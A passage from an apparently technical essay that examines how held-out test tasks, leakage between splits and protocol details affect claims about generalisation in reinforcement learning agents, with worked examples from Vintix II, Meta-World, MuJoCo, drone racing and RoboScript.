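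When several parameters vary, a test can extrapolate in one while interpolating in another, as *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. Such cases are worth reporting separately, because an average would hide a pattern like the one Goddard and colleagues found in regression, where models succeeded inside a narrow training range but failed outside it.

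A test can also combine familiar parts in a new way. For example, a robot that has carried heavy loads on dry ground and light loads on ice might have to carry a heavy load on ice. Both values are within the training range, but the pair is new. Kirk and colleagues borrow a classification of such tests from research on language and illustrate it with block stacking. *Systematicity* is stacking blocks in new configurations after mastering the basics. *Productivity* is going beyond the training tasks in size, for example by stacking more blocks. *Substitutivity* is coping with blocks of a new colour, when colour doesn't affect the physics.

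An agent that passes a test of systematicity has stored the parts separately enough to recombine them. Passing is evidence against replaying whole tasks, but the agent may still have recalled each part. An agent that ignores colour passes the substitutivity test without adapting to anything. New combinations may also be easier than new parts, as they were for linear attention in the regression theory.

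### New named tasks and new domains

Meta-World's harder tests, ML10 and ML45, hold out named tasks. The agent trains on 10 or 45 tasks, each with varying object and goal positions, and is tested on five others. In ML45 these are `bin-picking`, `box-close`, `door-lock`, `door-unlock` and `hand-insert`. The agent gets no label identifying the task. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), it has to learn reusable skills in training and then combine them in new ways. The official measure is the average success rate on the test tasks.

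A new name shows that the benchmark's designers considered a task different, but not how different it is. As *Hierarchical Transformers are Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2024) notes, the test tasks in ML10 are all related to training tasks. For example, agents train on closing a drawer and are tested on opening one. An agent that replayed the training task would push the drawer the wrong way, so success would be good evidence of more than replay. ML45's training tasks include opening and closing a door, and two of its five test tasks are locking and unlocking one. An agent that recalled how to approach a door could earn some of the reward on those two tasks, but that wouldn't count as success.

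Some results labelled "ML45" don't involve held-out tasks. *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022) considered the full benchmark too difficult and tested its agent on the 45 training tasks, a variant it calls "ML45-Train". *CSO* (2026) also uses only the 45 training tasks, and its policy receives an instruction such as "close the drawer". Papers that use the proper split can still differ in what the agent has to infer. *METTA* follows the convention of showing the goal coordinates in ML10 and ML45 and lets positions change between episodes, so mainly the type of task stays constant. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) uses the ML45 split but hides the goal and puts everything back in the same place after each episode, so its agent can benefit from remembering where the goal was.

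Bi-DexHands is a benchmark of 20 tasks for a pair of simulated robot hands. Its ML20 split has 15 training tasks and five test tasks: closing a door outward, opening a door inward, opening a door outward, handling a kettle, and passing an object between the hands. Only one training task, closing a door inward, involves a door. Polubarov and colleagues consider ML20 harder than ML45 because the hands have many more joints to control, the input formats vary, and there are fewer training tasks.

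The largest step would be to test on a new domain, with its own observations and actions. Kirk's framework doesn't cover this, since it assumes a fixed set of actions. Vintix II can't be tested this way either, because each format needs its own trained input and output layers. Polubarov and colleagues list this as an open problem. Success in a new domain would rule out the simplest kinds of recall, provided we know what was in the training data. Failure would be hard to interpret because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, it is easy to construct collections of tasks where generalisation is impossible without prior knowledge of the new ones.

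### What Vintix II holds out

The evaluation of Vintix II includes nearly every kind of split described so far. The table orders its ten domains roughly from small changes to large ones.

| Domain | Training tasks | Test tasks | What the test changes | Closest training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo (simulated bodies and arms) | 11 | 11 variants | Gravity 10% higher or lower, viscosity 0.05 or 0.1 | The same bodies with normal gravity and no viscosity |
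| MetaDrive (driving) | 17 | 4 | Road layouts, or obstacles on them | Other layouts of the same types |
| CityLearn (energy use in homes) | 20 | 4 | The last two months of a simulated year | The first ten months |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | 22 | 11 | Mixed weather | The same two building types in hot and cool weather |
| Industrial-Benchmark (simulated plant) | 16 | 5 | Setpoints 80 to 100 | Setpoints 0 to 75 |
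| ControlGym (control theory problems) | 9 | 3 | One aircraft, one cable, one physical equation | Other aircraft and cables, a different equation |
| HumEnv (humanoid movement) | 12 | 3 | A pose, a split and a rotation | Other poses and movements |
| Kinetix (2D physics puzzles) | 42 | 6 | Six puzzles chosen by hand | Other puzzles, some of them easier versions |
| Meta-World | 45 | 5 | The five ML45 test tasks | 45 other tasks for the same arm |
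| Bi-DexHands | 15 | 5 | The five ML20 test tasks | 15 other two-handed tasks |

The headline figure of 46 test tasks is the total for nine domains. The MuJoCo variants come on top of it. (For MetaDrive, the text of the paper gives 16 training tasks and five test tasks, but the task lists give 17 and four, which agree with the overall totals.)

Of the 46 "unseen tasks", 24 differ from training in a setpoint, the weather, the month, or the road and its obstacles. Another 19 are differently named tasks, or are at least counted as such in the split. ControlGym's three fall between these groups. The test aircraft and test cable are new members of known families, while the Schrödinger equation is a different problem from the equation in training. So about half of the "unseen tasks" are new conditions for a task the agent trained on, and an overall average would mostly reflect performance on those.

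The tests within that half also differ. The setpoint test measures extrapolation because all five values lie above the training range, although the lowest is only one step beyond it. The demonstrator's return changes gradually across the boundary, from −474 at setpoint 75 to −485 at 80 and −562 at 100. In SinerGym, mixed weather plausibly lies between hot and cool, which would make the test closer to interpolation. In MuJoCo, training includes only one value of gravity and one of viscosity, so there is no range to interpolate within, but the changes are small.

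The CityLearn tasks come from two phases of a competition, and Polubarov and colleagues held out the same two months from both. Some months look nearly the same in both phases. In the eighth month, for example, the demonstrator's returns are −434 and −430. If they had held out a month from only one phase, the training tasks could have included a near-duplicate from the other.

### Near-duplicates and close relatives

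MetaDrive's task names suggest a leak of this kind. The test tasks `cones_C_69` and `def_C_574` differ only in their prefixes from the training tasks `def_C_69` and `cones_C_574`. Polubarov and colleagues fixed each map's random seed so that its layout would not change between episodes. The number in each name is probably that seed, in which case each pair is the same road with and without traffic cones. The demonstrators' returns fit this explanation, at 535 and 552 for the first pair and 611 and 616 for the second, compared with a range of 535 to 922 across all type C roads. If so, an agent that had memorised the roads would have an advantage on two of the four test tasks. The other two use road types that occur in training, but with numbers that don't occur there for those types.

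HumEnv lists `rotate-x-5-0_8` in both its training and test splits. This may be a real duplicate, or the name may have lost a minus sign that distinguished two directions of rotation. The demonstrator returns used as reference scores are 220 in training and 211 in test, a difference that could come from two different tasks or from two measurements of the same one. The repeated name therefore isn't enough evidence of leakage.

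Removing exact duplicates still leaves closely related tasks, and an experiment on robot grasping gives an idea of how much they matter. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) started from a pretrained model that controls a simulated arm from images and written instructions, and trained it further on between 1 and 144 grasping tasks. They tested it on known objects in new scenes and on six new objects. Their methods train on the new experience, so this isn't in-context learning, but the same question about the split applies.

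With enough training tasks, success rates rose by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes and up to 39 with new objects. Training on more objects helped with both kinds of test, but training on more scenes of one object hardly helped with new objects. So, at least in these tests, generalizing to a new object was harder than generalizing to a new scene.

The gains on new objects also depended on which objects were in training. One method leaves the original model unchanged, samples several actions from it and picks the one with the highest estimated value. Its success rate on an unseen wine bottle rose from 24% to 44%, with most of the increase coming when the largest training set added bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers. The number of tasks also rose at that point, from 64 to 144, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of similarity. A smaller comparison comes closer to isolating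 it. When Korniak and colleagues trained on a single object and tested on a knife, training on a spatula worked better than training on a box. Similarity didn't always help. The method with the largest overall gains, which also retrains the model, improved only from 9% to 12% on the wine bottle.

Their training sets are nested, so each contains all the tasks of the smaller ones, and the six test objects stay the same. Readers can therefore see which additions to training coincided with a gain. The Vintix II evaluation has only one training set for its ten-domain model, so readers can't tell whether the `door-lock` score depends on the door tasks in training.

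### How the choice of test tasks affects the result

For ControlGym, Polubarov and colleagues preferred test tasks that share their input format with a training task. Their architecture requires this, but the choice excludes the most unfamiliar tasks from the test. Two of the three test tasks have a format that occurs in only one training task. `aircraft_1` shares its format with `aircraft_2`, and the Schrödinger equation with the only equation in training. During training, the format alone was enough to identify the task. A good score could therefore mean either that the agent adapted to the test task or that its policy for the matching training task also works there.

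In Bi-DexHands, the test task of passing an object between hands has 398 observation values and 40 action values. No training task shares this format, so the model has no layers to match. Polubarov and colleagues give the task a normalised score of 0 and call this conservative. This is more honest than dropping the task, but the 0 reflects a missing input layer and doesn't measure learning. Scores can also fall below 0. From a cold start, the agent scored −1.0 or worse on two of the other four test tasks.

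Kinetix normally trains agents on a large collection of randomly generated tasks and tests them on a fixed list. Polubarov and colleagues had demonstrators only for tasks on the fixed list, so they split 48 of those into training and test sets, picking the six test tasks by hand. They aimed for difficulty and variety, which if anything should make the test harder. But the training set includes an easier version of the test's walking task and three relatives of its arm task, and a different six might have given quite different results. Repeating the experiment with several random splits would show how much the results depend on the selection, but the model would have to be trained again for each split.

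A lack of demonstrators also limited the choice of tasks in ControlGym. Five of the aircraft tasks are in neither split because none of the standard controllers was stable on them. In SinerGym, Polubarov and colleagues left out combinations of building, weather and month that were too noisy. These exclusions make sense when the scores need a reliable expert as a reference, but the results apply only to tasks that some existing method can already solve.

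A held-out set loses some of its value once researchers use it to choose between designs. Polubarov and colleagues call their 46 tasks both a validation set, the usual term for data used in tuning, and a test set, and they compare designs on them. Replacing a simpler output layer with the one they adopted raised the prompted Meta-World score from 0.39 to 0.46 in models trained only on that domain. They present this comparison as a check on their choice. It doesn't show that they tuned the model on the test tasks, but they describe no separate set for tuning.

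The problem is likely to be larger when a team tries more designs. If ten designs are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score will be about 0.05 too high on average. With two designs, the excess is less than 0.02. A design may also happen to suit the five Meta-World test tasks, and repeating the runs on those five tasks would not reveal that. The usual remedy is a third set of tasks that nobody looks at until the design is final. In Meta-World, using five of the 45 training tasks for tuning would remove a ninth of the training tasks and leave the standard ML45 test unchanged.

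## Does changing a parameter make a new task?

Raising gravity by 10% gives a walking robot a new task by the formal definition, but its old gait may still work almost perfectly. Changing a parameter makes a new task in a useful sense only if the best behaviour changes too, and one can measure how much that change in behaviour matters.

### Visible and hidden settings

The framework of Kirk and colleagues, in which a setting c distinguishes the tasks, is known formally as a contextual Markov decision process. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, write it as

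M = (C, S, A, M′, γ)

C is the set of possible settings, and M′ turns each setting c into an ordinary Markov decision process with its own dynamics Tᶜ and its own reward Rᶜ. All settings share the same S, A and γ. The return of a policy π in setting c is

J(π, c) = E[Σₜ γᵗRₜᶜ]

where E is the average over any randomness in the environment and the policy.

A setting is hidden if the agent's observation doesn't include it. Gravity is hidden from a robot that observes only its joints' positions and speeds, but gravity affects how fast the robot falls, so a few transitions can reveal it.

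In SimpleDirection, a toy environment from Chapman and colleagues, a single transition would be enough to work out the setting. The state s, action a and setting c are each a pair of numbers, and the actions and settings range from −1 to 1. The next state is s′ = s + a + c, and the reward is s′ · c, so the best action is a pair of 1s or −1s whose signs match those of c. If all settings are equally likely, an agent that knows c earns 1 more on its first move, on average, than an agent that doesn't. After that move, the agent that didn't know c can calculate it as c = s′ − s − a, provided it remembers the transition, and can then choose the best action too.

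### What adaptation can earn

The most an agent can gain by adapting to the setting is

G = E_c[max_π J(π, c)] − max_π E_c[J(π, c)]

where E_c is the average over the test settings. In the first term, every setting gets its own best policy. In the second, one policy has to serve all the settings, and it picks each action from the current observation without knowing c or remembering earlier steps. G is never negative, and it is zero when a single policy is best everywhere. Decision theorists know this kind of difference as the expected value of perfect information.

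Suppose a test makes gravity 10% weaker in half the runs and 10% stronger in the other half, and the best policy for each value earns 100. One fixed policy earns 97 under weaker gravity and 95 under stronger gravity, which averages 96, so G is at most 4. An agent that cannot adapt can therefore score 96, and two training runs could easily differ by more than the remaining 4 points.

In a second test, the goal is on the left in half the runs and on the right in the other half. The agent can't see the goal and has time to try only one side per episode. A fixed policy that always goes left earns 100 when the goal is on the left and 0 when it is on the right. Choosing a side at random also averages 50, so the best fixed policy averages 50 and G is 50. Only this second test can distinguish an agent that adapts from one that doesn't.

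An adapting agent will usually collect less than G, because it first has to find out the setting. Suppose the goal stays on the same side for ten episodes and the agent tries the left first. In half the runs, it earns 100 in every episode. In the other half, it earns nothing in the first episode and averages 90. Its overall average is 95, so it collects 45 of the 50 points it could have gained by adapting.

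In many control tasks, a small parameter change is an even weaker test than its size suggests. Near a smooth optimum, the loss from a slightly wrong action grows with the square of the error. If the best action shifts in proportion to gravity, and a fixed policy loses 4 points when gravity changes by 10%, it loses about 1 point at 5% and about 16 at 20%. This rule doesn't hold where failure is abrupt. For example, a balancing robot may lose no points until gravity passes some value, and then fall over.

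G is hard to calculate exactly, but a definition from Chapman and colleagues gives an upper bound. They call a policy (U, ε)-optimal if its return is within ε of the best possible return in every setting in the set U. If a policy meets this condition without observing c or using memory, adaptation can add at most ε to the return in those settings. To estimate G directly, researchers can train a specialist for each setting and one memoryless policy on all of them, then compare the returns.

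A large G shows that the agent needs its context, but it doesn't separate task learning from task identification. If the agent trained with goals on both sides, it only has to work out which of the two known tasks this is. For learning, the better comparison is with the policies that the agent could have stored:

L = E_c[max_π J(π, c) − max_i J(πᵢ, c)]

Here πᵢ is the best policy for training task i, and the agent may pick whichever stored policy suits the test setting. When training includes both goals, L is zero even though G is 50. If the test goal is straight ahead, which neither stored policy reaches, L is 100.

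### Changed physics in Vintix and Vintix II

Polubarov and colleagues tested the first Vintix agent on 11 simulated bodies in the physics engine MuJoCo. They raised the viscosity of the surrounding medium from 0 to 0.05 or 0.1, or made gravity 10% stronger or weaker. The agent couldn't observe either quantity and began with an empty context. It came close to the demonstrator's return but took longer to do so than under normal physics.

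Polubarov and colleagues suggest, perhaps rightly, that the agent needed more rounds of self-correction. However, Vintix's returns also rise over the episodes on its training tasks, because it learned from records that begin with noise and end with expert behaviour. A rising curve in changed gravity could therefore be the same routine running more slowly, without any adjustment to gravity.

Vintix II (Polubarov et al.) made the same changes and reported one score per body rather than separate scores for gravity and viscosity. The table compares those scores with the demonstrator's returns.

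| Body | Demonstrator's return, normal physics | Demonstrator's return, changed physics | Vintix II score, cold start | Vintix II score, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,421 | 4,990 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,786 | 7,332 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 2,264 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Humanoid | 7,522 | 7,374 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| HumanoidStandup | 299,535 | 303,553 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 9,360 | 9,257 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
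| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 | 222 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Pusher | −24.7 | −23.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reacher | −5.6 | −5.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Swimmer | 96.3 | 95.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Walker2d | 5,357 | 5,169 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The scores are close to 1.0, which means only that the agent nearly matched the demonstrator's return in the changed physics. Their significance depends heavily on whether the demonstrator had trained for that physics.

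The demonstrators probably weren't retrained for the changed physics. For both agents, the MuJoCo demonstrators are networks trained to imitate the expert recordings in JAT, a public dataset. Polubarov and colleagues mention no retraining, although they don't rule it out. The returns also suggest there was none. InvertedPendulum gives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays upright, up to 1,000. Gravity that differs by 10%, or a somewhat thicker medium, shouldn't make the pole much harder to balance, so an expert trained for those conditions should get close to 1,000 again, but the demonstrator got 222. On Ant, the spread of the demonstrator's returns grew from 17 to 2,058, as one would expect from a policy that works under some of the changes but not others.

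If these are the old demonstrators, a score of 1.0 means that the agent did as well as a policy that never adapted. An agent that reproduced the behaviour it had learned for each body would get that score. For most bodies, it wouldn't have to work out which one it was controlling, because its input layer identifies the body.

On this reading, the demonstrator's two returns give a rough estimate of the return adaptation could have achieved, though the best possible return may itself differ in the changed physics. On eight of the 11 bodies, as in the gravity example above, the old policy loses less than 6% of its return, or nothing. It loses 22% on Ant, 33% on Hopper and 78% on InvertedPendulum. An agent that fully regained the normal return would score about 1.3, 1.5 and 4.6 on these three. Vintix II scored 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8 from a cold start, so it shows no sign of adaptation on the bodies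 where adaptation could have helped most. The 0.8 corresponds to keeping the pole up for about 179 steps out of 1,000.

Giving the agent demonstrations didn't help either. The prompted scores were lower on Hopper and InvertedPendulum, though the differences are within the noise. This is unsurprising if the demonstrations came from the same old policy, since demonstrations in which the pole keeps falling show little about how to balance it. Polubarov and colleagues also report that Vintix II's prompted return on the changed physics was 4% higher than the first Vintix's. That could simply mean that Vintix II copies the demonstrator more closely.

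Training a new expert for every combination of body and change, and publishing its return next to the old demonstrator's, would settle the matter. This would take 44 training runs. The comparison would show how much a policy earns without adapting and how much more it could earn by adapting.

### Higher setpoints

The results on Industrial-Benchmark are harder to dismiss. The five test setpoints (80 to 100) all lie above the training maximum of 75. Polubarov and colleagues trained the demonstrators with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, apparently in a separate run for each setpoint. If so, a score of 1.0 means that the agent matched a demonstrator trained specifically for a setpoint that the agent had never encountered.

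The first Vintix scored between 0.96 and 0.98 on the five new setpoints. Its scores for individual tasks average 0.97 on the new setpoints and 0.96 on the 16 training setpoints, although Polubarov and colleagues describe its final performance as slightly lower on the new ones. Vintix II scored 1.0 on all five from a cold start. With demonstrations in its context, it scored 0.8 at setpoint 80 and 0.9 at 95, so here too the demonstrations didn't help.

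Neither paper reports what the specialist for setpoint 75 would score at 80 or 100, though measuring it would take only a few test runs with existing demonstrators. If the score were close to 1.0, the new setpoints tested very little. We can't infer this score from the gradual decline in the demonstrators' own returns, because a higher setpoint could lower everybody's reward without changing the best way to run the plant. Random behaviour also gets worse, from −719 at setpoint 75 to −999 at 100.

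Changing the setpoint also changes the scale of the normalised score. Its unit is the difference between the demonstrator and random behaviour, which grows from 244 at setpoint 75 to 437 at 100. An agent that falls 20 short of the demonstrator therefore loses 0.08 at setpoint 75 but less than 0.05 at 100. Equal normalised scores thus mean a somewhat larger shortfall on the new setpoints.

The agent may be able to read the setpoint directly, since it is one of the six values in the benchmark's standard observation. For the first Vintix, Polubarov and colleagues normalised the observations, partly to make tasks harder to recognise from raw inputs. Depending on how they did this, the setpoint may or may not have remained readable. If it did, the agent could have learned one rule that takes the setpoint as an input and extended it a little beyond 75. That would be real generalisation, but it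 wouldn't require the agent to learn anything during the test.

### Generalising without adapting

Chapman and colleagues built a method that does this on purpose. It trains in a single setting, c₀, and constructs approximate experience for nearby settings. For each recorded transition, it estimates where the agent would have ended up in setting c:

s̄′ = s′ + (∂T/∂c)(c − c₀)

The derivative ∂T/∂c measures how the next state shifts when the setting changes. It has to come from known equations or a suitable simulator, so the method needs more information than trial and error provides. The method corrects the reward in a similar way, then trains the policy on the adjusted transitions with c as an extra input.

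Chapman and colleagues proved that, in sufficiently smooth environments, the resulting error in estimated action values grows at most with the square of the distance from c₀. The error followed this pattern in a small grid world where they could calculate the values exactly.

They also tested the method on a pendulum, varying gravity and the target position. It consistently beat ordinary training in one setting, and for some targets it did much better than training on real experience from nearby settings. On a simulated cheetah that has to run at a given speed, the method performed nearly as well at target speeds between 0 and 2 as at its training speed, while ordinary training got worse. Above 2.6, ordinary training did best.

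At test time, this policy receives the new gravity or target speed, c, as an input and applies a rule from training. It does not learn from what happens next. Adaptation offers no advantage here, because a single policy that receives c can represent the best behaviour for every setting.

Drone racing is a more demanding example, because the parameter is a whole racetrack. Green, Xing and colleagues trained one policy on a stream of computer-generated tracks and tested it on others, including four designed by people (*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, June 2026). In simulation, it completed 69.8% of its attempts, compared with 2.4% for the best earlier method and none for policies trained on a single track. A version that worked from camera images completed 60.8%. On a real drone, the main policy completed all four of the human-designed tracks.

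Each unseen track is a new task by the formal definition, but the policy has no memory, so it can't learn the track as it flies. Its observation includes the positions of the next two gates, which is apparently enough to decide how to fly. When Green and colleagues added memory with a recurrent network, their combined measure of success and speed fell by 13.4% and training took longer. They conclude that the observation already contains what the policy needs.

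The study also includes specialist policies, each trained on one track, which allow a rough estimate of how much knowing the track helps. The general policy's lap times were about 15% longer than the specialists'. Some of this gap may come from the specialists knowing what lies beyond the next two gates, which an agent could in principle learn over several laps. But a specialist also spends all its training on one track, so the 15% probably overstates the value of adaptation. The figure also excludes the 30% of attempts that failed, and a drone that has crashed at high speed rarely gets another lap in which to use what it learned.

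The training tracks made the difference. When Green and colleagues placed gates at random instead of along smooth, flyable curves, the policy's score fell by half. But unlike OmniRL, which had to infer the rules of each new environment from its context, the drone policy could directly observe everything that differed.

### Changes that should make no difference

A change that requires no adaptation can still be a useful test, because failure then needs an explanation. Green and colleagues took a policy trained only on a figure-of-eight track and added a gate on its usual flight path. The drone could have passed through the new gate by flying exactly as before, but after clearing it, the drone lost stability and crashed.

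They also took a policy trained on a single track and tested it on another. The first turn after the start was to the right on the training track but to the left on the new one. The drone still turned right and crashed.

The wrong turn is stronger evidence of memory than the crash. The extra gate changed the numbers in the observation, so the crash could have happened because the network reacted unpredictably to inputs it had never received. Turning right is a specific mistake that would have been correct in training, like pulling the odd-numbered arms in the bandit test of Laskin and colleagues. Green and colleagues found further support in the network that estimates future reward during training. It assigned high values only to a narrow corridor through the first gate for the single-track policy, but to a much broader region for the general policy.

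LIBERO-PRO, which builds on the benchmark LIBERO, extends this kind of test to robot manipulation. It alters familiar tasks by changing the objects, their starting positions, the instructions or the surroundings. Some of these changes affect the correct behaviour and others don't, so the two kinds need separate scores. A robot that fails because the table has a new colour has a different problem from one that reaches for a cup's old position.

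RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, has a clean version and a randomised one that varies the scene, including its appearance. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) uses the benchmark to compare trained policies with RoboScript, a system that leaves a foundation model's weights unchanged and stores what it learns as text.

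RoboScript begins with one demonstration of a task. The model writes down what the objects are for, which steps to take and how to grasp things, and then practises in a simulator. After each attempt, it revises its notes:

Cₖ₊₁ = U(Cₖ, τₖ, rₖ)

Here Cₖ is the current text, τₖ is the record of the attempt, rₖ is the feedback, and U is the same model acting as editor. A filter rejects any notes that contain coordinates, so the text can't store positions from a particular scene. When practice ends, the notes are frozen, and the robot has to perform the task in scenes it didn't practise on.

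| System | Success, clean scenes | Success, randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| FastWAM, a policy trained on clean demonstrations | 77.8% | 1.9% |
| RoboScript with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| RoboScript with GPT-5.6-Luna | 79.8% | 76.0% |
| RoboScript with GPT-6.1-Sol | 83.6% | 83.2% |

The first two rows are the clearest example. The two systems do equally well on clean scenes, but one of them fails almost completely when the scene changes, which a reader couldn't predict from the clean-scene column alone.

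FastWAM is an extreme case. The best trained policy in the comparison, which had 50 demonstrations, averaged 61.7% over the clean and randomised versions, against 83.4% for RoboScript. Fang and colleagues also report that no trained policy kept more than 65.1% of its clean success under randomisation, so the best one must have succeeded in at least 75% of clean scenes and at most 49% of randomised ones. It had evidently learned something that carries over, though much less than its clean score suggests.

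These drops in success rate show that the trained policies depended on features of the training scenes, but not how. FastWAM might have replayed stored movements, like the drone that turned right, or it might have learned the task but failed to recognise the objects in an unfamiliar scene. Recordings of the failures could help distinguish these explanations, since a robot that reaches for an object's old position is replaying, while one that moves aimlessly probably isn't.

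Fang and colleagues conclude that a robot can learn a manipulation task in its context as well as in its weights, and their scores on these 50 tasks support this. It is less clear that learning in context explains the robustness, because RoboScript differs from the trained policies in several other ways. It locates objects mainly from depth measurements, which new colours and lighting should barely affect. It moves using ready-made functions for grasping and placing, plus extra skills that a coding agent writes for each environment. The model also has more than "one demonstration" to work with, because it practises in a simulator and, after a failed attempt, receives a diagnosis based on the simulator's exact data.

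The practice may well be essential. Fang and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-6 Astra did no better with a demonstration from a different layout than with no demonstration. One could look for the source of the robustness by training an ordinary policy with the same depth-based object descriptions and grasping functions, then randomising the scenes. If that policy also kept its score from the clean scenes, the robustness would come from how RoboScript perceives and moves, not from the text in its context.

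## Which details of the test protocol change the result?

Two teams can test their agents on the same five Meta-World tasks and still measure different abilities, because their protocols can differ in where the goal is placed from one episode to the next, what the agent observes, how long it may practise, and what its context contains at the start.

### Moving goals

In ML1, the Meta-World test with a single task and many goal positions, the agent has to find a hidden goal over several episodes, so the goal must stay in the same place throughout. Two generalist agents took their Meta-World setup from JAT, in which the goal moves between episodes. One is the first Vintix, and the other is *REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024), which looks up similar situations in demonstrations of the new task. In the Vintix II paper, Polubarov and colleagues point out that moving the goal between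 episodes breaks the ML1 protocol.

An agent can learn where the goal is from earlier episodes only if the goal's coordinates are hidden and don't change between episodes. If the goal moves, or the agent can already see its coordinates, earlier episodes mainly help the agent work out what kind of task this is.

Researchers don't agree on whether hiding the goal from the agent is standard. According to *Meta-World+*, the goal is hidden in meta-reinforcement learning and visible only in multi-task training. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) hides the goal at every step of ML45, so the agent has to infer both the type of task and the goal, while *METTA* shows the goal.

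The training setup can also differ from the test setup. In *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, the hidden goal stays fixed during the test, but the training data came from episodes that each had a new random goal. A model therefore gains nothing in training from looking for the goal's position in earlier episodes, even though this helps in the test.

For Vintix II, Polubarov and colleagues kept the goal fixed in both the training data and the test, which reduced the variety of goals in training. The first Vintix trained on 15 recordings of each Meta-World task, with 1,000 episodes per recording, so its training data could have included about 15,000 goal positions per task. With one goal per recording, there would be 15. Polubarov and colleagues give no count, but they say the training data for Vintix II included "orders of magnitude fewer" positions.

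This may have lowered Vintix II's scores considerably. On five training tasks, including `coffee-push` and `peg-insert-side`, the first Vintix scored between 0.91 and 1.01, while Vintix II scored 0.0 from a cold start. But the training method also changed, and Vintix II scored higher on `coffee-pull` (1.0, compared with 0.07 for Vintix), so the goals can't be the whole explanation.

Polubarov and colleagues also report that Vintix II, with no demonstrations, scored 85% on held-out goals in the training tasks, 3% better than REGENT with 100 demonstrations. But the goals moved only in REGENT's tests, so the small difference is weak evidence about which agent is better. Polubarov and colleagues don't say whether Vintix II could observe the goal's coordinates. If it could, the 85% score doesn't measure its ability to find a goal.

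### What the input gives away

The most obvious leak is a label that names the task. In *AMAGO-2*, Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with reinforcement learning on many tasks at once, without letting it use any information about which task was active or how many there were. This also rules out the indirect uses of labels that are often found in multi-task methods, such as giving each task its own output layer or rescaling its rewards.

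Even without labels, an agent may be able to identify the task from the scene. Grigsby and colleagues note that one look at which objects are on the table could be enough for an agent to know whether it has to open a door or move an object. Meta-World's observations have space for two objects, and the second space contains zeros when a task has only one, which also helps narrow down the task.

Vintix's separate input layers give the model little information about which task it faces in Meta-World, where the training tasks share a format, but more in other domains. In Bi-DexHands, four of the five test tasks have the same number of observation and action values as six of the 15 training tasks, so the format rules out the other nine. In MuJoCo, seven of the 11 bodies have a format that no other body shares.

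The raw values of observations and rewards can also identify a task. This is partly why the first Vintix received normalised observations. Polubarov and colleagues write that normalisation significantly improved its performance because the model had to rely more on its context. If one task gives rewards of up to 1 per step and another gives up to 10, a single reward may be enough to tell them apart. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* notes that the second version of Meta-World's reward functions uses a more consistent scale, partly to prevent this. If a paper mentions only "Meta-World rewards", readers can't tell which version it used.

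In Kinetix, the set of 2D physics puzzles, the agent must make a green shape touch a blue one while avoiding red ones. An agent that sees the colours can apply this rule to every puzzle. Polubarov and colleagues removed the colours from the observation so that Vintix II would have to infer from its context which shapes matter.

On the training puzzles, however, Vintix II came close to the demonstrator's performance in the first episode after a cold start, when it had hardly any context. It may have picked up some clues from the reward, which also depends on the distance between the shapes, but it more likely recognised the puzzles from their layout. Removing the colours took away one clue to the puzzle's identity but left the layout as another. Only unfamiliar puzzles can test whether the agent can infer the reward.

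### Can an agent work out the ML45 test tasks?

Vintix II did much worse on the ML45 test tasks from a cold start than with demonstrations. Polubarov and colleagues suggest this may be because adapting to these tasks without additional information is unrealistic. They cite two earlier papers, but both make a weaker claim.

In a single sentence, *AMAGO-2* calls it unrealistic to learn task adaptation from only 45 training tasks "without additional assumptions". The argument is that training on 45 tasks is not enough for the agent to learn a general way of exploring unfamiliar ones. The experiments on task diversity make this plausible, since OmniRL did poorly on unseen tasks even after training on 1,000 simpler ones.

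The other paper, *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021), trained MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment, on the 45 tasks. MuZero succeeded in 77.2% of attempts on those tasks but only 17.7% on the five test tasks. After further training on the test tasks, its success rate on them rose to 76.7%.

Anand and colleagues offer several explanations for the poor transfer. The learned model may be biased towards the training tasks. The agent could read only the last 15 frames, which gave it little information about the task. An agent that understands the physics also still has to discover what the new task rewards, and they think this may be the main bottleneck. They don't conclude that the tasks are impossible to infer.

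The tasks themselves don't establish that adaptation is impossible either. Locking and unlocking a door may look alike at first but require opposite movements, so an agent might not be able to tell from the first observation which is wanted. But Meta-World's standard rewards change as the arm makes progress, so an agent that tries both movements gets evidence about which is right. The difficulty is making useful attempts. Anand and colleagues list the original benchmark result for RL², the recurrent in-context learner, which succeeded in 33.3% of attempts on the ML45 test tasks. That is poor, but higher than one would expect if adaptation were impossible.

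MuZero reached 76.7%, so agents can learn these tasks from reward, but it needed 10 million steps and changes to its weights. Vintix II can read at most about 4,000 transitions, so it would have to explore far more efficiently.

Demonstrations remove most of this burden, because they show both the movement and where the reward is. The task then tests whether the agent can apply the demonstrated behaviour when the objects are in new positions. A prompted score and a cold-start score on the same task therefore measure different abilities, and averaging them makes no sense.

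An instruction such as "unlock the door" specifies the goal but not how to reach it. It can also leave the agent less to learn by trial and error. Grigsby and colleagues trained an agent on 50 types of task in BabyAI, a collection of small grid worlds with written instructions. The agent got two attempts at each new layout, including layouts from 18 unseen task types. The second attempt improved results on only a small set of the tasks.

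### How much context is enough?

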